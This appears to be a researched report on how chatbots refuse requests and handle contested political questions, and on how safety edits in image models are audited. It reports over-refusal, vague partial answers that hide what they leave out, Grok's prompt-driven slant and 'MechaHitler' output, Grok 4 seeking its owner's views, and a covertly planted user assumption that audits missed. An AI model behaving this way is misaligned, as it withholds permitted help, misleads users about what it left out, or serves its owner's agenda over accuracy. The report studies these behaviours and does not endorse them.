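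| Low | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| High | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 82% | 100 | 58% |

The model refuses requests about group A 24 percentage points more often than requests about group B. At each level of rated harm, it refuses requests about the two groups at the same rate, so the difference in rated harm explains the whole gap. If it refused 80% of the low-harm requests about group A but still 50% of those about group B, harm would not explain that difference.

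The raters might share the assumptions of the people who trained the model. To guard against this, researchers could recruit raters from many groups and compare their ratings with outside evidence, such as records of hate crimes. They could also add details to prompts that should not affect risk, such as a favourite team, to see how much refusals vary for no good reason.

Differences between users are harder to judge this way, because an answer contains the same information whoever reads it, and the risk depends on what people do with it. Researchers would need to know how often people in each group misuse such answers. Even if the rates differed, deciding whether to restrict someone because of what others in their group do would still require a value judgement.

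### "Cannot" and "should not"

A refusal can mean that the model is unable to do something or that its developer doesn't want it to. Von Recum and colleagues sorted refusals into 16 categories, divided between "cannot" and "should not". The "cannot" categories include missing information and missing skills, and the "should not" categories include privacy, legal compliance and sexual content. Some refusals belong to both groups. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic picture can't draw it and wouldn't be allowed to if it could.

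The wording of a refusal often obscures whether the model is unable to write the text or forbidden to. Khorramrouz and Levy's list of the most common refusals includes "I can't help with that" and "I cannot fulfill your request", although the models were capable of writing the text. A user reading this can't tell whether to rephrase the request, try another tool or accept that a rule forbids it.

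Even people who study refusals often disagree about how to classify them. Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public training datasets, and four people independently labelled 501 of them. All four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they chose four or more different categories. The researchers deliberately picked unusual cases, so disagreement is probably less common in the data as a whole. They attribute much of the disagreement to refusals that gave no clear reason. A model trained on such examples is likely to learn to refuse without giving a clear reason.

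### How people react to different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot responses, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The participants saw ordinary questions, such as how to start a fire without matches, each with a harmless or a malicious motive to imagine having. The chatbot then answered fully or used one of four kinds of refusal:

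- A direct refusal declined without a reason.
- An explanation gave the reason.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave a vague, general answer without any sign that the chatbot was holding something back.

People rated each response on scales from 1 to 7. The first row of the table gives the estimated ratings for full answers, and the other rows show how much each kind of refusal changed those ratings.

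| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

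Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did on every measure in the table. Worryingly, though, people rated this vague answer as slightly more transparent than the refusal that included an explanation, even though the researchers had designed the vague answer to hide that it was incomplete. The participants apparently couldn't tell what was missing, so high ratings show that people like this kind of response but not that it informs them well.

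The imagined motive had almost no effect on what people considered ethically appropriate. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus more on how a model refuses than on detecting intent. The study may understate the effect of motive, because the participants were playing a role and the researchers had checked that every answer was harmless. People might judge a full answer differently if it really helped someone commit a crime.

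The paper also reports that malicious motives made refusals more damaging. Its regression can't establish this, because one variable, whether the response suited the motive, follows exactly from the motive and whether the chatbot refused. Many different sets of coefficients would therefore fit the data equally well. Adding the published coefficients together does give differences that the data can support, and by this measure refusals lowered helpfulness slightly more when the motive was harmless. A direct refusal lowered it by 4.05 points with a harmless motive and 3.30 with a malicious one. For partial compliance, the drops were 1.56 and 1.28.

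Zheng and colleagues then found that nine language models seldom used partial compliance. They also tested six models of the kind developers use to score responses during training. These often ranked partial compliance below the other kinds of refusal, and several ranked direct refusal highest when the motive was malicious. Training on such scores would steer a model away from partial compliance, the kind of refusal people liked best.

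### From hard refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different training objective that it had used for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues argue that the older training depended too much on how a request was worded. For example, o3 gave full details when asked for the electrical settings needed to ignite a small amount of firework material from a distance, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

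The new method, called safe completion, judges the response instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without practical details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI then trains it further with the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of the policy has a safety score of 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the response is. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering something useful instead.

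OpenAI's revised policy allows questions about car thieves' most effective methods, but only a broad overview in reply. With made-up scores, the reward might work like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
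| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Here, training would favour the general overview, but it would favour the advice on protecting a car if the model that scores helpfulness gave that advice 0.7 instead of 0.5. The safety score rules out some responses, and the helpfulness score largely determines which of the rest becomes the substitute.

OpenAI tested safe completion on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment, it trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion made responses safer when a request could serve either good or bad purposes, and safety was about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. The remaining violations tended to be less serious.

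On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2, and concrete alternatives 3. The rise is therefore partly due to responses now offering advice or alternatives, which the training had rewarded.

Human reviewers provide better evidence because they used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They compared the two versions, and then o3 with GPT-5, on 2,000 prompts that were mostly about illegal behaviour.

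| | Controlled test: refusal training | Controlled test: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged safe (%) | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Judged more helpful (%) | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

The controlled test is the fairer comparison, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The reviewers clearly found responses more helpful with safe completion, which didn't make the responses less safe.

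Judging the output might also reduce unequal treatment, because the decision should depend less on who seems to be asking. But the policy still requires the model to refuse if a user states a clear intention to do harm, even when the information is allowed. The published tests didn't compare groups or users, so they don't show whether GPT-5 treats users more equally than o3 does.

### What fills the gap

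When a model simply refuses, the user knows that there is no answer and can look elsewhere. A partly helpful response offers something the user didn't ask for, and the choice of what to offer reflects assumptions about the user. When GPT-5 received the firework question, it declined to give numbers and offered advice in case the user was working on a licensed professional display. It recommended American fire safety standards and federal regulations, and offered to draft a checklist for dealing with suppliers. This advice is sensible for a professional in the United States, but of little use to a physics student or someone in France.

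GPT-5 did at least state what it was leaving out. The reward encourages clear explanations when the model refuses, but the published formula has no separate term for telling users that a general answer is incomplete. Such an answer could therefore score well without mentioning the missing details, much like the partial compliance that participants rated as transparent.

Developers can avoid this by keeping the refusal and adding to it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that keeps the model's refusal but steers the rest of the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. The user can then see that the model has declined and also get some help, although the developer's training still determines which alternatives appear.

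## Default viewpoints on contested questions

A developer can set a chat model to respond to disputed questions by default in several ways: refusing to answer, listing the main views, reporting what experts think, stating a position or agreeing with the user. Each default, even one that sounds neutral, treats something as settled and gives some people's views more weight than others'.

### One question, six answers

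*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) discusses a user who asks what percentage of the overall budget should go to primary and secondary schools. The 30% reply in the table comes from the paper, and the other replies are made up.

| Response | Possible reply | What it treats as settled | Whose views count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't advise on political questions." | That the question is too political to answer | The developer's |
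| Avoid | "The current allocation is 30%." | That the current budget is a sensible starting point | Those of whoever set the budget |
| List views | Arguments for more, less and the same | Which views are reasonable enough to include | Those of the people on the list |
| Report expert consensus | Findings on spending and exam results | Who is an expert, and that exam results are what matters | Researchers' |
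| State a position | "About 35%." | The facts and the priorities | Those of whoever shaped the training |
| Mirror the user | "More" to a user who wants better schools, "less" to one who wants lower taxes | The user's priorities | The user's |

Fisher and colleagues point out that the 30% reply can seem to endorse the current figure, although it only states a fact.

The best option depends on the question. Reporting expert consensus works well for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", a factual question even though politicians argue about it. It can't settle the school budget, because researchers can estimate what extra money achieves but not whether that is worth more than a new hospital. Listing views suits the budget question better, but on climate it could make a weakly supported claim look as credible as a well-supported one. A developer therefore has to decide which disputes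 are about facts and which are about values, and people often disagree about that too.

### Measuring models' opinions

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test from 1,498 questions that Pew Research had asked Americans about subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. They found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

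A model can misrepresent people's views by reflecting the wrong group, or by reflecting the right group but leaving out the disagreement within it. For example, if 80% of a group approves of a president and the model always answers "approve", it matches the majority but leaves out the other 20%.

That model is long out of date, but researchers still find a lean in newer ones. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, report that closed models scored as markedly more culturally progressive than models anyone can download. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 10⁻²⁵), but the *p*-value doesn't indicate its cause.

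Sakhawat and colleagues also asked models to classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model's score on an opinion test may be a poor guide to how it judges other people's writing, since a progressive reader might be expected to see neutral articles as leaning right. They conclude that a single left–right scale is not enough.

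Another weakness of opinion tests is that few users give chatbots questionnaires. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall therefore asked people to judge the kind of answers that users might see. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants compared answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them.

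Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that respondents perceived this lean in nearly every model on 18 of the 30 questions. One widely used model leaned left on 24 topics. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

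Because the parties agree, these ratings are hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion of technology companies. But the study measures perceived slant, so its baseline is American public opinion in 2025. An accurate statement can seem slanted to people who believe otherwise, and the same answer might seem right-wing in another country.

Westwood and colleagues also tried to reduce slant by telling the models to be neutral. The models then expressed more ambivalence, people saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. Since the topics were mostly trade-offs between values, the ambivalence probably didn't make the answers much less accurate. On a question with a well-supported factual answer, the same instruction could make a model sound less certain than the evidence warrants.

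### How OpenAI and Anthropic define bias

Developers have also written their own definitions and tests. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, has a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarises this principle as saying that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* explains that users can change the tone and add instructions, but these settings aren't supposed to change the facts.

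OpenAI tests this with about 500 questions. For each of 100 topics, it wrote a neutral question, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. GPT-5 then scores the answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view with charged language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
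- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one
- refusing a political question without a reason the Model Spec accepts.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score 0. When the models did show bias, they mostly stated opinions, covered only one side or escalated the user's language, and seldom refused to answer.

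OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but it acknowledges that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political responses.

Charged liberal questions shifted the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. This could mean that the models are more responsive to pressure from the left, or only that the liberal questions were more extreme. The published examples differ in more than political slant. The charged liberal question about the border mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't involved. The mild versions also differ in subject, since one asks why conservatives oppose immigrants and the other asks about the costs of an open border.

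Anthropic's test avoids some of this problem because it compares answers to deliberately opposed requests. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Anthropic wants its model Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral terms, and be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would accept. Claude should also stay accurate and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic puts these rules in Claude's system prompt and rewards matching behaviour in training. One trait it has trained for is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

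The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. For example, one request might be to argue for a Democratic health policy and the other to argue for a Republican one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

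| Model | Even-handed (%) | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | None |
| Grok 4 | 96 | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89 | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | Meta's |

The top four are too close to rank. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Anthropic tested it without a system prompt, while it had just added instructions to Claude's system prompt to behave in the way the test rewards. Anthropic notes that system prompts can appreciably affect the results. All six models are now old.

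A Claude model may not judge Claude fairly, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge. Given the same instructions, the two judges agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

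The companies' tests penalise different things:

| Behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a political request | Penalised unless the Model Spec allows it | Counted separately |
| Stating a political opinion as the model's own | Penalised | No separate score |
| Helping one side more than the other | Only as one-sided coverage | The main score |
| Leaving out opposing views | Penalised unless the user asked for one side | Counted separately |
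| Dismissing or inflaming the user's view | Penalised | No separate score |
| Getting the facts wrong | No separate score | No separate score |

Suppose a test asked a model for the evidence that humans cause climate change, then for the evidence that they don't, and checked whether both answers gave equally strong evidence. An accurate model would have much more to offer for the first request, and could lose points for it. Anthropic lists accuracy among its aims, but this score doesn't measure it.

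Both tests also concentrate on the United States and don't cover everything users see. OpenAI left out answers that draw on web searches, where the choice of sources can create a slant. Anthropic tested one answer at a time, so its test wouldn't detect a model that gradually adopts the user's view in a long conversation. Anthropic's rules also don't bind businesses that build on Claude through the programming interface, so those businesses can give Claude their own viewpoint.

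### How a few instructions changed Grok

The chatbot Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how easily a developer can change a default viewpoint. WBUR (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by the next morning. As in concept erasure, something had to replace the removed answer, and the new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's own.

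The New York Times tested such changes systematically, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, using xAI's system prompts from different times in 2025. This is close to a before-and-after audit of the instructions, although it may not reproduce exactly what users saw.

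With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The two claims are compatible, since one concerns deaths and the other the number of incidents, but a user who read only one would get a very different impression from a user who read only the other.

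By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). xAI's instructions clearly changed the answers, but the company couldn't precisely control how.

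The best evidence that the instructions caused the slant comes from a version of Grok for businesses that runs without them. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, and its answers were similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. "Neutral" again depends on the baseline, since Americans had rated most of those models as left-leaning.

New instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Users noticed a change in its answers without formal testing. One reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental," citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025).

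Some effects went far beyond a change in political leaning. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update from the night before, which had accidentally restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI removed lines from the instructions, compared the results, and traced the behaviour to three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. These last two have no political content, but in a thread of hateful posts, matching the tone meant adding more hate.

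Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points instead to a published instruction from the weekend before, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The two changes came so close together that outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

Some shifts came from individual employees rather than company policy. In February 2025, an employee changed Grok's prompt so that it blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that nobody had approved the change (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, another employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it.

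By default, Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts when users asked its opinion on a controversial subject, although it had no instruction to do so. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The company then added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis.

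Four months later, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. xAI had changed its prompts in the meantime, but the two tests also measured different things. Anthropic tested whether a model helps both sides equally when asked, and the New York Times tested which side it takes when a user asks a direct question. Both results could be right even for a single version of Grok, because a model can write excellent essays for both parties and still give its owner's opinions by default.

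### The American order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It governs which language models federal agencies may buy, not what companies may offer to the public. Agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
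- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The exception at the end considerably weakens the neutrality rule, because a vendor can comply by disclosing its ideological judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt. An openly slanted chatbot might therefore pass, while one with a mild but undisclosed slant would fail.

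*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set out agencies' detailed duties in December 2025. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. Every new contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report violations. They must also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem.

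At a minimum, the memo requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask for more, including system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. Grok's history suggests that system prompts can matter more than any of the required items.

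The rules exempt national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there too. They also don't require agencies to impose the terms on free, open-source models. Image generators fall outside the main requirement, even though the order's first example of bias is a set of images. Agencies should still apply the guidance to these tools "where practicable". The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

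Agencies then began to write the principles into their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on them in May. A March draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, named DEI as an "ideological dogma" (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026). Technology companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles", among other things, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

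The final version is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that a formal rulemaking is to follow.

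The Pentagon has kept the original language. In a January 2026 memo, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the department's head of contracting policy sent its buyers templates for enforcing both principles and told them compliance was mandatory.

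By December 2026 the order and Vought's memo are both in force, but companies see different versions of their wording. A contractor selling the same model to two agencies could face a neutrality rule at one and only have to make a reasonable effort towards accuracy at the other.

### Restoring neutrality or imposing a view?

Supporters of the order have some good evidence. Gemini's images of diverse Founding Fathers were historically wrong, and the order cites a model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements while complying for other groups. Westwood and colleagues' respondents, including many who might have welcomed a left lean, saw one in nearly every model. A government that serves citizens of all parties can reasonably want to buy tools that most of them consider fair. The requirements are also fairly modest in practice. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes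 Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information.

Critics can reply that the order names only one side's dogma. It describes DEI as including both the distortion of facts about race and sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Unlike distorting facts, mentioning a concept is not inherently a fault. For example, an accurate explanation of why Black Americans are less likely to own their homes would include past discrimination in lending, and the truth-seeking principle seems to require including it. An official who relied on the order's description of DEI could still count that explanation as ideological.

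It is unclear how much weight that description carries. It appears in the order's statement of purpose, and the definitions section doesn't define DEI, "ideological dogmas" or "partisan". Hall, who co-authored the slant study, argues more broadly in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration hasn't explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into government censorship. Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors for their own bias tests, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests measure different things, and neither scores factual accuracy separately.

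The critics' case is strong against the order but weaker against some of the later texts. Vought's memo repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and GSA's clause no longer mentions partisan judgments. A rule against unsolicited ideological content could apply to both sides equally, but that depends on how officials enforce it, and a vague rule gives them a lot of discretion. A vendor that can lose a contract at any time also has a reason to avoid whatever the current administration might dislike, even if no official complains.

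### Can a model be approximately neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible in theory and in practice, but that developers should still try to get closer to it. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

One of the theoretical arguments Fisher and colleagues make is that no position on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is a view too. This is a good objection to a model that recommends a school budget halfway between the parties' proposals. It is weaker against a model that describes both proposals and recommends neither, because such a model favours tolerance and open debate but doesn't favour either budget. Fisher and colleagues partly concede this in their discussion of alternative views, accepting that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance.

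They also argue that taking no position favours the stronger side. That can be true when a model withholds information people need, such as by refusing to tell members of a minority what their rights are. It is less plausible for the school budget, since a user who gets no recommendation can still look up both sides' arguments.

People can test a model's neutrality by comparing how it treats opposing requests, as Anthropic does with paired requests. Another argument is that nobody could verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are too uncertain and outsiders can't know a developer's intentions, but this comparison requires knowing neither. Paired requests are an imperfect measure, though their flaws are practical ones that better tests could reduce.

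The technical argument, based on training data, human raters and randomness, establishes that perfect neutrality is unattainable, which few developers would dispute. For example, a model might put the left's argument first half the time and the right's first the other half, making it neutral on average even though each user sees a biased order.

A bigger difficulty is the word "approximation", which suggests a single target that a model can be nearer to or further from. Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques, and some of them pull in opposite directions. Let *M*(*x* | *K*) be a model's answer to question *x* when it has information *K* about the user. "Uniform neutrality" requires

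*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

for any two users with information *K* and *L*. "Reflective neutrality" gives each user a model that shares that user's leaning, so a liberal and a conservative should get different answers. A developer who moves closer to one of these standards moves away from the other.

Under "neutrality through diversity", the market as a whole counts as neutral if different systems have different biases. If most chatbots lean left, Grok's move to the right would be an improvement by this standard, even if it made Grok's answers less accurate. Fisher and colleagues add the sensible condition that users must know each system's bias.

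They compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality does well on everything except control. Refusal is safe, clear and fair, but it is unhelpful and gives the user no choice. The techniques seem better described as separate standards, which a developer has to choose between for each kind of question, than as steps towards one ideal. This supports their practical advice even if their theoretical argument is overstated.

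Their own experiment shows how much depends on that choice. They chose the response they wanted for each type of question, then tested four models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. On political opinions, they wanted several viewpoints or an openly labelled bias. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while R1 took a side without acknowledging it in about 21% of cases and Llama in about 8%. GPT-4o scored best overall, but it also labelled the responses, and humans who checked a small sample agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

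Fisher and colleagues asked models about 48 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They treated the statements as settled, so they counted a direct answer as the right response. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time. Claude listed several views in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%, which the researchers considered too cautious. Most people would agree with them about the ban on slavery. But the Declaration also includes a right to medical care, and American parties disagree about whether the government should guarantee it. Answering "yes" to that question takes a side in a political dispute, while listing several views presents a right in the Declaration as a matter of opinion.

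## Measuring what a safety edit changed

The companies' political tests score a finished model, so a bad score doesn't show which instruction or training step caused it. A before-and-after audit can isolate the effect of one edit by running the same prompts with and without it and comparing the outputs. OpenAI did this with its filtered GLIDE model in 2022, but the demographic figures it published in 2025 compare whole systems and are easy to misread.

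### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know what a new prompt-rewriting rule does to an image system.

1. Write the prompts before looking at any output. Include underspecified prompts ("a nurse"), prompts that name the attribute ("a male nurse"), prompts whose facts settle it ("the Founding Fathers") and prompts without people.
2. Choose the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the starting noise, and use the same ones on both sides. Each picture made without the rule then has a partner made with it.
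3. Switch on the rule and change nothing else, including the model version, the filters and the system prompt.
4. Have people or software label the pictures without knowing which side they came from. Count refusals and unreadable pictures as separate results.
5. Compare the two sides prompt by prompt, and only then overall.
6. Repeat the comparison for attributes the rule wasn't meant to touch, such as age, clothing and surroundings.

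Prompts that name an attribute matter because models don't always follow them. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts, each set describing one scene neutrally, with a stereotype and with its opposite. When all three pictures Qwen-Image made from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time. An edit that balanced the neutral pictures but didn't close this gap would pass a test that used only neutral prompts.

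Refusals can also distort a comparison. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral requests. If 60% of the pictures it returned had shown women, the share across all requests could have been between 47% and 68%, depending on what the missing pictures would have shown.

Turning one edit on and off measures its effect only with the other edits in place. If an output filter blocks more pictures of women than of men, a rule that adds "woman" to prompts will seem weaker with the filter on than with it off. Testing two edits therefore takes four runs, one with neither edit, one with each edit alone, and one with both.

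### Without the unedited model

Outsiders can follow the whole procedure on downloadable models. WORLDVIEW did so by giving open models original and rewritten prompts, and EMMA did so by comparing Stable Diffusion with edited copies. Companies rarely offer the unedited version of a commercial system, so outsiders have to use weaker comparisons.

One method compares the finished system with an outside reference. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* uses prompts that mention an occupation, a place or a surname, and compares the racial mix in the pictures with a reference distribution. This shows how far the system is from the reference, but not which edit caused the difference. Many automated audits use equal shares as the reference, "without a well-justified target", as Smith and colleagues put it.

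Another way to measure what a safety edit changed is to compare successive versions of a model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers and grouped the recurring ones, and a second step checked them on 500 new prompts. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Google had documented neither change. But a new version can contain hundreds of changes, so the comparison doesn't identify which one caused a given difference.

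The same study included a test with a known answer, using a small model deliberately trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither of the two methods tested found the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out, and the model never stated it. A general-purpose audit could therefore miss a hidden default about the user, though prompts about clothes or health might have exposed this one.

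Fuller access to the models might help. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token, and reports that this comparison can reveal a change even on text unrelated to it. Kempf and colleagues tried a similar comparison of tokens and mostly found differences in formatting, so it's unclear how well this approach would find a default about people.

### OpenAI's 2025 figures

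In March 2025, OpenAI introduced image generation built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares this image generator with DALL·E 3 on underspecified prompts. Some were for one person, such as "a doctor", and others were for a group, such as three construction workers.

| | One person: DALL·E 3 (%) | One person: GPT-4o (%) | Groups: DALL·E 3 (%) | Groups: GPT-4o (%) |
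|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86 | 79 | 61 | 56 |
| Female | 14 | 21 | 35 | 44 |
| White | 90 | 67 | 81 | 64 |
| Black | 0 | 19 | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian | 7 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Indian | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Latino | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI concludes that the newer system is less biased on all its metrics. For pictures of single people, the racial variety score rose from 0.13 to 0.36, but the East Asian share fell by more than two thirds, both for single people and in groups. The variety score can't show that drop because it depends only on how evenly the pictures are spread across the categories, not on which group has which share.

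OpenAI plans to use the variety score as a key measure of progress on gender. The score is highest when men and women have equal shares, so in practice this makes equal shares the target, even though OpenAI writes that its data don't imply a single "correct" balance.

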